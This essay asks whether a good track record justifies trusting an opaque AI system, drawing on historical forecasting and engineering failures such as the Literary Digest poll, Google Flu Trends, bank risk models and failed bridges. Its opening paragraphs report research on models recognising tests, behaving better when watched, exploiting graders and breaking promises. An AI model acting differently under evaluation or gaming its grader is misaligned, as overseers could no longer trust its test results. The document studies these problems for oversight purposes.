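Test results are harder to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it sees no sign of a test. It will misbehave in 1% of tests but 10% of the time in ordinary use. This differs from an ordinary distribution shift because the model's recognition of the test causes the gap.

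Current models recognise many tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had seen only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic had earlier chosen not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 so often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

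A model may also be aware of a grader without mentioning it. According to Digital Applied, Anthropic found signs of this in about 24% of Fable 5's training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating the grader. In 6%, the model was exploiting the situation. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training score fell. So the awareness affected what the model did, at least in training.

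Recognising a test does not always make a model look better, because the model may guess wrongly about what the test rewards. OpenAI describes a test of whether models would refuse dangerous instructions, in which models correctly recognised that they were being tested but wrongly concluded that obeying would earn the reward. By the end of one training run, some of the models' reasoning about tests was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

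### Separate checks, real outcomes and honesty training

An overseer can keep some checks out of training, and even a mediocre check can reveal that something has gone wrong if training has not affected it. For example, the river authority could hire an outside engineer who catches half of the invisible errors, and keep her verdicts from the supplier. She would find errors in 1% of approved releases before the retraining and 6% after it, while the hydrologists' approval rate climbed to 100%.

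But a check that was not used in training can still share the weaknesses of the checks that were. The programming students in the 2024 experiment wrote their own tests, which the model had never seen, and wrong programs still passed every test in some of the sets. The outside engineer's inspection would be of little use if she relied on the same flood model as the hydrologists. Her verdicts also lose some of their value if the supplier uses them to choose which version to sell. If 20 bad versions each have a 5% chance of passing her inspection by luck, independently of one another, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

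Another reply is to judge a system by what happens later, as the comparison with true correctness in the 2024 experiment suggests. A bridge blocked by driftwood floods the road even if the flood model leaves driftwood out. If the supplier trained the system on actual floods and shortages, driftwood errors would count against it, provided that the authority had chosen the right outcomes to record. But serious outcomes are rare and come too late to prevent the first harm. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" only after incidents during cybersecurity tests. It explained in its August 2026 risk report that these incidents had made it less certain.

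Rewarding correct answers also doesn't control how a model reaches them. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being right. If the suggestions are usually right, the model can earn that reward by following them, but if it learns to do this, it will be wrong whenever the suggestion is. Their formula for changes in how much wrong suggestions swayed the answers closely matched the measurements.

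Finally, training can reward honesty directly. OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and found that the models also improved on a range of other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, including on subjects outside the training data, but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

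Better behaviour on unfamiliar subjects is stronger evidence than better behaviour on the training tasks, but it still does not show whether a model has become honest or has learned that graders reward honesty. The late o3 snapshot broke its promise only 9% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, so an overseer who saw only that result would have thought it fairly trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues could tell otherwise because they also tested a copy that had learned the opposite about the grader. They are unsure whether this method will keep working if more capable models learn to notice that somebody has altered their beliefs.

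## Predictive models that failed after long success

The dam system is invented, but real forecasters have also trusted good records and then been badly wrong. Their failures had four main causes: an unrepresentative sample, a changed data source, a kind of event missing from the record, and people's reliance on the model, which can change the outcome being predicted. Most of the famous cases involved more than one of these.

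### An unrepresentative sample: the *Literary Digest*

In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine, mailed ten million postcard ballots to predict who would win the presidential election, and about 2.4 million people replied. Its final report, *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936), described the survey as "a Poll that has always previously been correct". The magazine forecast 54% of the vote for the Republican, Alf Landon, and 41% for President Franklin Roosevelt, who won 61%.

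The *Literary Digest* had named the winner of all five elections since 1916. But by the (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) formula, five successes in five attempts justify only a 6 in 7 chance of a sixth. The first poll also covered only five states and the second only six, according to Chance, Kerr and Palmer in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*.

Naming the winner is also an easy test when an election is one-sided. In 1928 the poll gave the Republican Herbert Hoover 63.3% of the vote, and he received 58.2%. It overestimated his share in every state, but he won so easily that few people minded. Claude Robinson, who studied such polls, pointed out in 1932 that an error of this kind would make a forecast wrong only in a close race. He suggested correcting each poll by the error of the previous one. That would not have corrected the 1936 forecast, because the average error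 across the states was close to zero in 1932. When Chance and colleagues applied the 1932 errors to the 1936 poll returns, the adjusted forecast still had Landon winning.

Textbooks usually blame the mailing list, which came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations and so favoured the well-off. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested this explanation with a May 1937 survey that asked people whether they had received and returned a *Digest* ballot. He estimates that 54% of people with a telephone or a car voted for Roosevelt. The larger problem was that nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's. The poll's error in Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote was 19.6 points, of which Lusinchi attributes 5.9 to the list and 13.7 to nonresponse. The exact split is uncertain, since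 64% of those surveyed said they had returned a ballot, but the true figure was 24%.

The editors had noticed the problem in 1932, when they told readers that too few Democrats in Massachusetts and Rhode Island had sent back their ballots. They correctly predicted that Roosevelt would win both states despite their own figures. In 1936 they again thought that their figures for the two states were too favourable to the Republican candidate, Landon, but this time they predicted that he would win both states, and he lost them.

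The Literary Digest could also have seen a warning in its 1936 ballots, which asked how people had voted in 1932. According to Lusinchi, Roosevelt would have received only 48% of the 1932 vote among those who replied, compared with the 57% he actually received. Chance and colleagues describe how reweighting the replies to match the 1932 result would have given Roosevelt 276 of the 531 electoral votes, far fewer than the 523 he won but enough to predict his victory. The correction would have required no theory of why people vote as they do.

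The pollster George Gallup often gets credit for predicting the magazine's failure. HuffPost's *Dr. George Gallup and the Literary Digest Poll* quotes a comment in which Lusinchi calls this a myth. Gallup wrote in July 1936 that a *Digest* poll taken then would show Landon ahead, and he expected a close election. His final forecast of Roosevelt's share was almost 7 points too low.

### A changed data source: Google Flu Trends

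In 2008 Google began using searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) compared 50 million common searches with official figures and kept the 45 that together gave the best match. The selection required no prior knowledge of influenza. On 42 weeks of data set aside for testing, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, which came out one to two weeks later.

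The model first failed in spring 2009, when a new strain of flu arrived outside the usual season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reports that flu-like illness reached 2.7% of visits nationally, while the model's estimate peaked at 1.5%. The model detected only 3% of the outbreak, measured as illness above the normal level for the time of year. Some of the chosen searches had probably tracked winter rather than flu. "High school basketball" had been among the 100 best matches, though not among the final 45.

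Google introduced a new model that September, and it failed in the opposite direction. At the peak of the 2012/13 season, it estimated the share of visits at 10.6%, when the true figure was 6.1%. By September 2013, its estimates had been too high in 100 of the previous 108 weeks. The problem attracted little public attention until early 2013, about a year and a half after it began.

The most likely cause of the model's errors was Google's changes to its search engine. In 2011 the company began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it began to offer possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could produce more flu searches for the same amount of flu. *Mistaken Analysis* (Lazer, 2014) criticises Google for assuming a constant relationship between flu searches and flu while the search technology was changing. The evidence is circumstantial. Searches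 for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors.

The model had earned its reputation by correlating closely with the official figures, but correlation could not have revealed this problem. It measures only how closely two series rise and fall together, so estimates that were always exactly double the truth would score a perfect 1. In the 2012/13 season, the model's estimates still accounted for 90% of the weekly variation in the official figures, although they implied 2.7 times as much excess illness as those figures did.

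Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic among healthy people might inflate their model's estimates, but a panic would be unlikely to inflate them for two years. They did not warn about changes to the search engine, and a flu expert outside Google would have had little reason to think of such changes.

The official figures provided a regular check on Google's model, even though they arrived late. A simple projection from old official figures had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for the model. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the model still supplied useful information. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

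### A kind of event missing from the record: banks' risk models

Large banks estimate each day how much they could lose from trading the next day. A 99% value-at-risk figure is a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, which *Exceptions to the rule* describes as two or three days a year. Days with larger losses are called breaches. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reports the number of breaches in the third quarter of 2007, when the market for American mortgage debt was collapsing. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so the expected number is about 0.6 breaches per bank.

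| Bank | Confidence level | Breaches expected | Breaches reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 0.6 | 16 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 0.6 | 7 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 3 | 10 |

If UBS's model had been accurate and each day independent of the others, the chance of 16 or more breaches would have been about two in a billion billion. Campbell reports in *The risk of value-at-risk* that breaches rose sharply again across the industry in 2008. UBS lost 4.4 billion Swiss francs in 2007 and 20.9 billion in 2008, mostly on American property debt.

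These were UBS's first breaches since 1998. An accurate 99% model should have produced about 20 breaches in the intervening years, and the chance of it producing none was less than one in a billion. The lack of breaches was therefore evidence that the model did not measure what it was supposed to measure. Regulators and managers had little reason to complain, because the model seemed too cautious.

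O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found the same pattern at five large American banks. Before June 2007 the banks' estimates were far too cautious and there were almost no breaches, partly because the banks counted fees and interest as trading income, which offset some losses. During the crisis there were too many breaches, often close together. Over the whole period these errors largely balanced out, so four of the five banks had breach rates that did not differ significantly from 1%, even though their estimates had been unreliable during the crisis.

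The banks had calculated possible losses using one to five years of past market movements. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, UBS had used data from five years of "relatively positive growth" and had not analysed the particular risks of the housing market. The Swiss banking regulator, the SFBC (2008), concluded that major risks had gone unrecognised until the crisis unfolded.

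Some people had seen the weakness earlier. O'Brien and Szerszen cite a 2002 study that found clusters of breaches at large American banks after Russia defaulted on its debt in 1998, and a 2002 critique that stressed how limited such models are in unstable markets. The better model in their own tests used only each bank's past profits and losses, with no information about housing, and raised its estimate quickly after large swings. It still had too many breaches during the crisis, but fewer than the banks' own models, and they did not cluster. Tran and Tran likewise found that simple models of this type easily outperformed the internal estimates of seven international banks. A bank could have learned from such a model that its risk had risen, but not which investments to sell.

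### Reliance that changes the outcome: Zillow

If many banks must sell when their estimated risk rises, their sales can push prices down and raise the risk further. O'Brien and Szerszen found only weak support for this in their data. The banks' estimates did rise together during the crisis, but mainly because they all adjusted slowly.

Zillow, an American property website, is a clearer example of how using a model can make it less accurate. It had published estimates of house prices since 2006, and in 2018 it began buying houses to resell. By 2021 it reported a typical error of about 2% for homes already on the market and about 7% for others. The error was lower for homes on the market largely because the model could use sellers' asking prices. A house that Zillow bought directly from its owner usually had no asking price, so the 7% figure was more relevant. Zillow also needed to know what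 a house would sell for several months later.

Owners know things about their houses that are missing from a model's data, and they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose a company bases its offers on a model that values many $400,000 houses, half of them $28,000 too high and half $28,000 too low. The model's average error is zero. If 80% of the owners with high offers accept and 20% of those with low offers do, the company will overpay by an average of $16,800 on the houses it buys. The model is still as accurate over all houses, but the owners' choices have changed the reference class from all houses to those the company buys. Economists have studied this kind of selection since George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for used cars.

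In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. That November it announced that it would stop buying, cut a quarter of its staff and write down the value of its homes by $304 million. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices, which had moved in both directions by more than the company had thought possible. Zillow has not published figures that separate the effect of selection from the effect of a volatile market. Its error became apparent within months, much sooner than Google's, because every resale tested an estimate and a bad one cost the company money.

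### A developer's figures and a hospital's

A model's track record can mislead even if nothing changes afterward. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record-keeping software, used data from 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems to build a model that estimates patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

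In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where it scored 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the threshold to their own patients. That would change the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the score, which takes every possible threshold into account.

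The model was trained on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and its inputs reflected what doctors were already doing. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that it scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection, it did about as well as chance. Much of its apparent predictive ability seems to have come from the doctors' suspicions. Any hospital could have discovered this by checking when the alerts came, without examining how the model worked.

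### Long-Term Capital Management

A better understanding of their subjects might not have saved these forecasters. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management failed even though its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options. Its investors had earned about 20%, 43%, 41% and 17% after fees in the four years from 1994 to 1997.

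Many of Long-Term Capital Management's investments rested on the simple and well-supported idea that two nearly identical bonds may trade at slightly different prices because one is easier to sell, and that the gap should close as they approach repayment. The fund bought the cheaper bond and bet against the more expensive one. Because the gaps were tiny, it borrowed more than $25 for every dollar of its own. In August 1998 Russia defaulted, and frightened investors rushed into the bonds that were easiest to sell, so the gaps widened. Roger Lowenstein's history of the fund, *When Genius Failed*, reports that its models had estimated a likely maximum one-day loss of $35 million. On August 21 it lost $553 million. By late September it had lost about 90% of its capital, and 14 banks and brokers took it over for $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

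Many of the gaps did close later, and the rescuers got their money back, so the partners were largely right about where prices would end up. They underestimated how far prices could move first, partly because other firms had copied their trades and had to sell at the same time. Their theory largely left out who else held the same bonds and how long lenders would wait. The theory probably also increased the danger, since people who could explain their profits so well felt safe borrowing more. If understanding includes knowing what would make an answer wrong, the partners had less of it than their reputation suggested. Outsiders could not easily have known this, and in 1997 most overseers would have trusted them.

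### Simple rules that outperform experts

Many studies in psychology support the same conclusion. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as which parolees would reoffend or which students would do well. The rules matched or beat the experts in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. The experts were clearly better in only eight studies, and in most of those they had information that the rules lacked.

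The rules can be crude. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that adding up a few relevant factors with equal weights often beats expert judgement. One reason is that people may judge the same case differently on different days. Lewis Goldberg found in 1970 that a formula fitted to a psychologist's own diagnoses was usually more accurate than the psychologist.

Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula might correctly predict that a certain professor will nearly always go to the cinema on a particular evening, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. However, experts see such exceptions too often, and when researchers let them overrule a formula freely, they usually do worse than the formula alone. A jammed gate at the dam would justify overruling the model, but a hydrologist's vague unease about the releases probably wouldn't.

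This research is strong evidence that a person who understands a subject should often defer to a rule with a better record, but it is weaker support for trusting opaque systems. Anyone can read a rule with five factors, and experts chose those factors because they had reason to think them relevant. Google's engineers let a computer choose from 50 million searches, which made chance correlations much more likely. Most of the studies also measured average accuracy on cases much like those used to build the rule. They show that a formula usually predicts better than a parole board, but not how well it would predict after a change in the law.

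### Why famous failures are a biased sample

The cases above can show how good records mislead, but not how often, because people remember forecasters like the *Literary Digest* for their failures. Suppose 1,000 forecasting systems each have ten good years, and five of them fail badly in the eleventh. A book about famous forecasting disasters would include those five and leave out the other 995, so its readers might well conclude that a good record is worthless.

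The same bias affects the warnings. Historians look for early critics of a model after it has failed, and if there were enough critics, one of them will usually have said something apt. Few people count the warnings about models that kept working. Learning how much such warnings are worth would require collecting them before the outcomes were known.

Grove and colleagues came closer to a fair sample because they set out to include every study they could find, regardless of its result. The river authority could likewise ask its supplier for a list of every river where the system has run, including those where the customer has stopped using it.

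## Engineering that worked before it was understood

Famous failures are poor evidence of how often unexplained methods work, and defenders of opaque AI can point to older technologies that worked very well before anyone could explain them. In 2017 the AI researcher Ali Rahimi said in a prize lecture that machine learning had become "alchemy", a collection of tricks that worked for reasons no one knew. Yann LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the telescope preceded the theory of optics. He compared Rahimi's complaint to "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot", the French engineer who founded the theory of heat engines. Rahimi answered in *Response to Yann LeCun* that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that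 newcomers could learn what experts had picked up by practice.

LeCun was defending a way of doing research. As an argument for accepting opaque answers, his point needs more steps:

1. People relied on steam engines, masonry vaults and general anaesthesia before anyone could explain why they worked.
2. They were right to do so.
3. Opaque AI resembles those technologies in whatever made it right to rely on them.
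4. So people may rely on opaque AI.

Critics have challenged the first premise. VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* quotes the objection that engineers based the older machines on natural science, so they knew more than LeCun allows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that AI developers' lack of understanding of their own creations is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The objection is partly right about steam, but anaesthesia is a fairly clear precedent. The second and third premises depend on what people used in place of a theory.

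### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen's first successful engine began pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712. It used atmospheric pressure, which scientists had measured in the previous century, but nobody had a theory of how heat produces work. Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of one in 1824.

Engineers measured a steam engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot for each bushel of coal. John Smeaton's improved version of Newcomen's design reached 7 to 10 million. Watt saw that the engine wasted heat by cooling and reheating its cylinder at every stroke. He added a separate vessel for condensing the steam, and his engines eventually reached 26 million. From 1811 the mines of Cornwall published their engines' duty every month in *Lean's Engine Reporter*. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* connects these reports with the development of the high-pressure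 engine. Engineers could see whose changes had saved coal and copy them, and average duty roughly tripled in thirty years.

But duty measured how efficiently an engine used coal, not how safe it was. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) describes how manufacturers built high-pressure boilers before they properly understood them, and for decades learned mainly from accidents. After one of Richard Trevithick's boilers exploded in 1803, killing four men, he added a second safety valve that the operator could not tamper with and a lead plug that would melt if the water ran low. Others were slower to act. *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* quotes a witness who told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that boilers under factories, often in the charge of inexperienced people, were not inspected at all. So the second premise holds better for a pumping engine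 at a mine than for an uninspected boiler beneath a crowded workshop, although the theory behind both was the same.

### Masonry vaults

Medieval masons could not calculate the forces in a vault. They used rules of proportion, such as one that François Derand published in 1643 for the thickness of the wall that holds up an arch. The mason divides the curve of the arch into three equal parts, draws a straight line across the lowest part, and extends it downwards and outwards by its own length. The end of the line marks the outer face of the wall. This makes the wall a quarter as thick as the arch is wide for a semicircular arch, and thinner for a pointed arch, which pushes outwards less.

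In 1966 the engineer Jacques Heyman explained why the masons' rules of proportion worked. The stone in a typical vault carries only a small fraction of the load that would crush it. A vault usually falls because its shape lets it hinge open, which depends on its proportions rather than its size. A church twice as large in every direction has eight times the weight on four times the area, so the stress on the stone doubles. Stress that was a tenth of what the stone could bear becomes a fifth, and the shape is as stable as before. The masons did not know they had this large safety margin, but it protected them when they copied a small church on a larger scale.

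Cathedral builders also got quick feedback, because an arch had to stand by itself as soon as they removed its wooden frame. A vault could pass this test and still fail later. The choir vault at Beauvais, the tallest of its time, collapsed in 1284, twelve years after its completion. The surviving cathedrals are also a favourable sample, since the worst designs fell down long ago.

The same habit of scaling up could be disastrous with other structures. Galileo described large ships and obelisks that broke up spontaneously after their builders scaled them up from smaller, successful ones (American Institute of Steel Construction [AISC], 2006). A wooden ship starts much closer to its breaking point than a vault does, so doubling the stress can break it.

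### General anaesthesia

Surgeons began to use ether widely after a public demonstration in Boston in 1846. They did not know how it caused unconsciousness, and scientists still have only a partial account. But an anaesthetist could give the vapour gradually and watch the patient's breathing, eyes and muscles. If the patient became too deeply unconscious, the anaesthetist could stop, and the patient would breathe out most of the ether. The London doctor John Snow measured how much vapour air can hold at different temperatures, built an inhaler to control the dose, and described the stages of anaesthesia.

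Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently discovered that the better a substance dissolves in olive oil, the less of it is needed to anaesthetise an animal. This rule predicted the strength of new anaesthetics quite well without explaining it. Chemists later found substances that dissolve well in oil but do not anaesthetise animals.

Anaesthetists could not detect every danger by watching the patient. Halothane, introduced in 1956, occasionally caused fatal liver damage days after the patient woke up. A large American study in the 1960s put the rate of such deaths at about 1 in 35,000, far too low for any one anaesthetist to notice.

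People accepted these risks because the alternative was surgery without anaesthesia, or no surgery. This makes the second premise easy to defend for ether in 1846. For AI, the alternative is often a competent person doing the same work more slowly, so similar ignorance is harder to justify.

### What engineers know besides theory

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, divided engineering knowledge into six types in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, by Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, lists them as fundamental design concepts, criteria and specifications, theoretical tools, quantitative data, practical considerations, and "design instrumentalities", meaning ways of thinking about a design and judging it. Stacey and colleagues would add a seventh type, explicit methods, such as procedures for listing how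 a part might fail. Theoretical tools are only one type on either list, so an engineer who lacks theory may still know a great deal.

One of Vincenti's examples is the aeroplane propeller. During the First World War, William Durand and E. P. Lesley tested 48 model propellers at Stanford University, systematically changing features such as the shape and angle of the blades, a method Vincenti calls parameter variation. A designer could then estimate the performance of an untested blade angle from the results for the angles on either side of it. Theory could not yet safely replace these tests. In *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory*, Durand and Lesley later described the state of the corrections the theory needed as "far from satisfactory".

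Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes how a theory misled engineers in his own laboratory. In 1946 a new theory predicted that a triangular wing would have less drag at supersonic speeds if its thickest part were further forward. Vincenti's team built one wing with its thickest part at the middle and another with it further forward, and found the opposite. To see why, they coated the wings with glycerin, ran the wind tunnel, and dusted them with talcum powder, which stuck where smooth airflow had left the surface wet. The air flowed smoothly over about three-quarters of the first wing but only a quarter of the second. Moving the thickest part forward had reduced one kind of drag, but it had also made the airflow turbulent and so increased friction, which the theory did not account for.

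Vincenti's team trusted the measurement over the theory, as LeCun would recommend, but they also needed to know about turbulence to find out what had gone wrong. Watt knew where his engine was losing heat, and Snow knew what dose he was giving. They worked without a deep theory but could answer many "what if" questions about their own devices. An overseer who has only a system's track record has much less information.

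### Three designs that outgrew their records

In the 1840s British engineers often built railway bridges from cast-iron beams. Single beams rarely exceeded about 30 feet, so for longer spans the engineers joined several end to end and added wrought-iron ties as a precaution. Robert Stephenson's bridge over the River Dee was the longest of this type, at nearly 100 feet. The engineer and historian Henry Petroski (*American Scientist*, 2004) cites evidence that the government inspector disliked the design but passed it in 1846 because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. The bridge collapsed the following year, just after workers had loaded gravel onto it. According to *The 30-year failure cycle* (Brady, 2013), the beams twisted and buckled sideways, and the ties had made this worse by squeezing and bending them. The inspector had set aside his own judgement because of the track record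 of shorter bridges, in which this danger was small.

The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a longer record to rely on. Wind had destroyed several early suspension bridges, so in the mid-nineteenth century John Roebling stiffened his with trusses and diagonal cables. These worked so well that later engineers stopped worrying about wind and began to leave them out. Brady compares the Tacoma Narrows Bridge with the George Washington Bridge, which had opened in New York in 1931. The Tacoma span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the New York bridge, and its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000. In November 1940, four months after it opened, it shook apart in a wind of 42 miles per hour. Engineers had already seen other slender bridges, including the Golden Gate, move in the wind, but had treated the movement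 as a nuisance to fix with extra cables.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, flew much higher than earlier airliners, so its cabin had to hold more pressure. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954, killing 56 people. Metal fatigue caused both crashes. Each flight stretched the cabin a little and let it relax, until a crack spread from a corner of an opening. Jackson's *Engineering and Software Engineering* counts these crashes among the most notorious engineering failures.

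De Havilland had tested the Comet's cabin for metal fatigue. A section of cabin had survived about 18,000 cycles of pressure, yet the first aircraft to break up had made only about 1,290 pressurised flights. Investigators found that the company had earlier used the same section for a strength test at up to twice the normal pressure. The overload had stretched the metal at its weakest points, which delayed cracking and made the test section more resistant to fatigue than any aircraft in service. The company had also expected a cabin with so much spare strength to resist fatigue, but strength under a single large load is a poor guide to how metal will withstand thousands of smaller ones. After the first crash, engineers modified the Comets to deal with every cause they could think of, but a second aircraft broke up about two weeks after flights resumed.

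### A major bridge failure every thirty years?

In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. They noticed that the most prominent bridge failures had occurred roughly thirty years apart.

| Bridge | Year | Years since the last | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | – | Cast-iron beams buckled |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | 32 | Wind blew down a weakly braced structure |
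| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | 28 | Compressed members buckled during construction |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | 33 | The deck oscillated in the wind |
| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | 30 | Steel plates buckled during construction |

Sibly and Walker attributed the failures to "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". A factor that hardly mattered in the early, small examples of a design mattered more as engineers built larger ones. Meanwhile, engineers had forgotten the reasons for the original design rules, and therefore the limits within which those rules were valid. Thirty years is roughly how long one generation of engineers takes to replace another, but Sibly and Walker offered the interval as a point for discussion rather than a serious finding.

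Petroski turned it into a forecast. In the early 1990s he suggested that a major bridge would fail around 2000, most likely a cable-stayed one, whose deck hangs from cables that run straight to its towers. None did, and he then proposed that two footbridges had fulfilled the prediction: the Passerelle Solferino in Paris, which opened in 1999, and the Millennium Bridge in London, which opened in 2000. Both swayed so much under walking crowds that they had to close, even though engineers had tested the Paris bridge with 150 people dancing on it. These cases fit the explanation, because designers of footbridges had overlooked the sideways push of people's steps. But neither bridge fell, and Petroski chose them after the forecast had failed. When a bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that it "might still be in the range". Brady reports that he later excluded the collapse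 because undersized connecting plates had caused it.

The forecast is hard to refute if a swaying footbridge counts as a success, and five dates picked from 143 accidents are weak evidence of a cycle. The explanation based on forgotten limits is better supported, but it fits some bridges better than others. It fits the Tay Bridge less well, because engineers had already built spans at least as long, and the head of the inquiry called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained". *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) reports that each failure Sibly analysed came at a time of longer spans, more slender designs, growing confidence in analysis or shrinking safety margins. This pattern would be stronger evidence if somebody had checked how often such times passed without a disaster.

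The cable-stayed bridges may have survived because engineers were watching them. The cables of China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge swung by as much as four feet in the wind until engineers fitted dampers. Petroski points out that nobody fully understood the aerodynamics, and he worries that such repairs make designers overconfident. Still, the engineers seem to have prevented a failure by noticing the movement and correcting it, even though their theory was incomplete.

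### Whether safety margins work for software

A safety margin relies on continuity, meaning that small changes in conditions produce small changes in behaviour. If a beam holds 20 tonnes, engineers can expect it to hold any smaller load placed in the same way, so one test covers a range of cases. The margin also relies on engineers knowing which kind of stress to test for, as de Havilland discovered.

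Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually lacks both. A program can work for one input and fail for its neighbour, and it has no equivalent of the load on a beam, where passing a test with a heavy load shows that lighter loads are safe. In 2007, for example, Microsoft Excel displayed 850 × 77.1 as 100,000 instead of 65,535, although it multiplied nearly all other numbers correctly. No test with larger numbers would have covered that case. Software also often does something new, so its designers cannot copy a proven design as a mason or bridge builder could.

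Neural networks are a partial exception, since many respond smoothly to small changes in numerical inputs. An AI system for the dams might recommend slightly larger releases for slightly more rain. But this smoothness is not guaranteed, and it is especially doubtful for language models, since a harmless rewording of a prompt can make a harmful answer far more likely. Task length is perhaps the closest equivalent to a load, because AI agents tend to fail more often on longer tasks. But an agent that finishes a long task may still fail at a short one.

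The river authority could instead apply the safety margin to the river's flow. If the valley can carry 500 cubic metres of water per second without flooding, the hydrologists could set a hard limit of 400 on the total flow that the system's releases may produce, and keep part of each reservoir empty for storms. They would need to understand the valley to do this, but not the system. The margin would leave them with less stored water in a dry year, and it would work only against the kinds of harm they had planned for. Many uses of AI have no equivalent, because nobody knows what a safe distance from a wrong legal argument or a flawed proof would be.

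### Staged release and monitoring

Software engineers can reply that they have never depended on safety margins. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) attributes software's reliability to design reviews, targeted tests and the steady removal of errors from widely used products, much as in other branches of engineering. Developers can make that last step safer by releasing a new version to a few users first and watching for problems.

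Suppose a new version of an AI model gives a harmful answer once in 5,000 requests, and its users make 100,000 requests a day. If everyone gets the new version at once, they will receive about 20 harmful answers on the first day. If only 1% of requests go to it, there will be about two in ten days, with an 86% chance of at least one. If somebody recognises a harmful answer, the developer can withdraw the version before most users have seen it. Starting with a small share of requests therefore gives some of the protection that anaesthetists had when they increased a dose gradually and Cornish engineers had when they tried a change on one engine.

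The protection is weakest for rare or delayed errors. A ten-day trial in dry weather would not reveal how the dam system handles floods, and a patient's recovery from an operation did not reveal liver damage from halothane. Fixing errors as they appear also becomes less productive over time, because the most frequent ones show up first. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini describe, increasing testing nearly twelvefold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. Repairs can also introduce new faults.

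Copies of an AI model also share their faults. Nineteenth-century boilers varied in age, workmanship and upkeep, so they mostly burst one at a time, and each explosion was a warning to the owners of the rest. If every river authority in a country uses the same model, an unfamiliar kind of storm could cause the same mistake on many rivers in one night. The authorities could reduce this danger by keeping some rivers on an older version or a conventional program, even if those were slightly less accurate.

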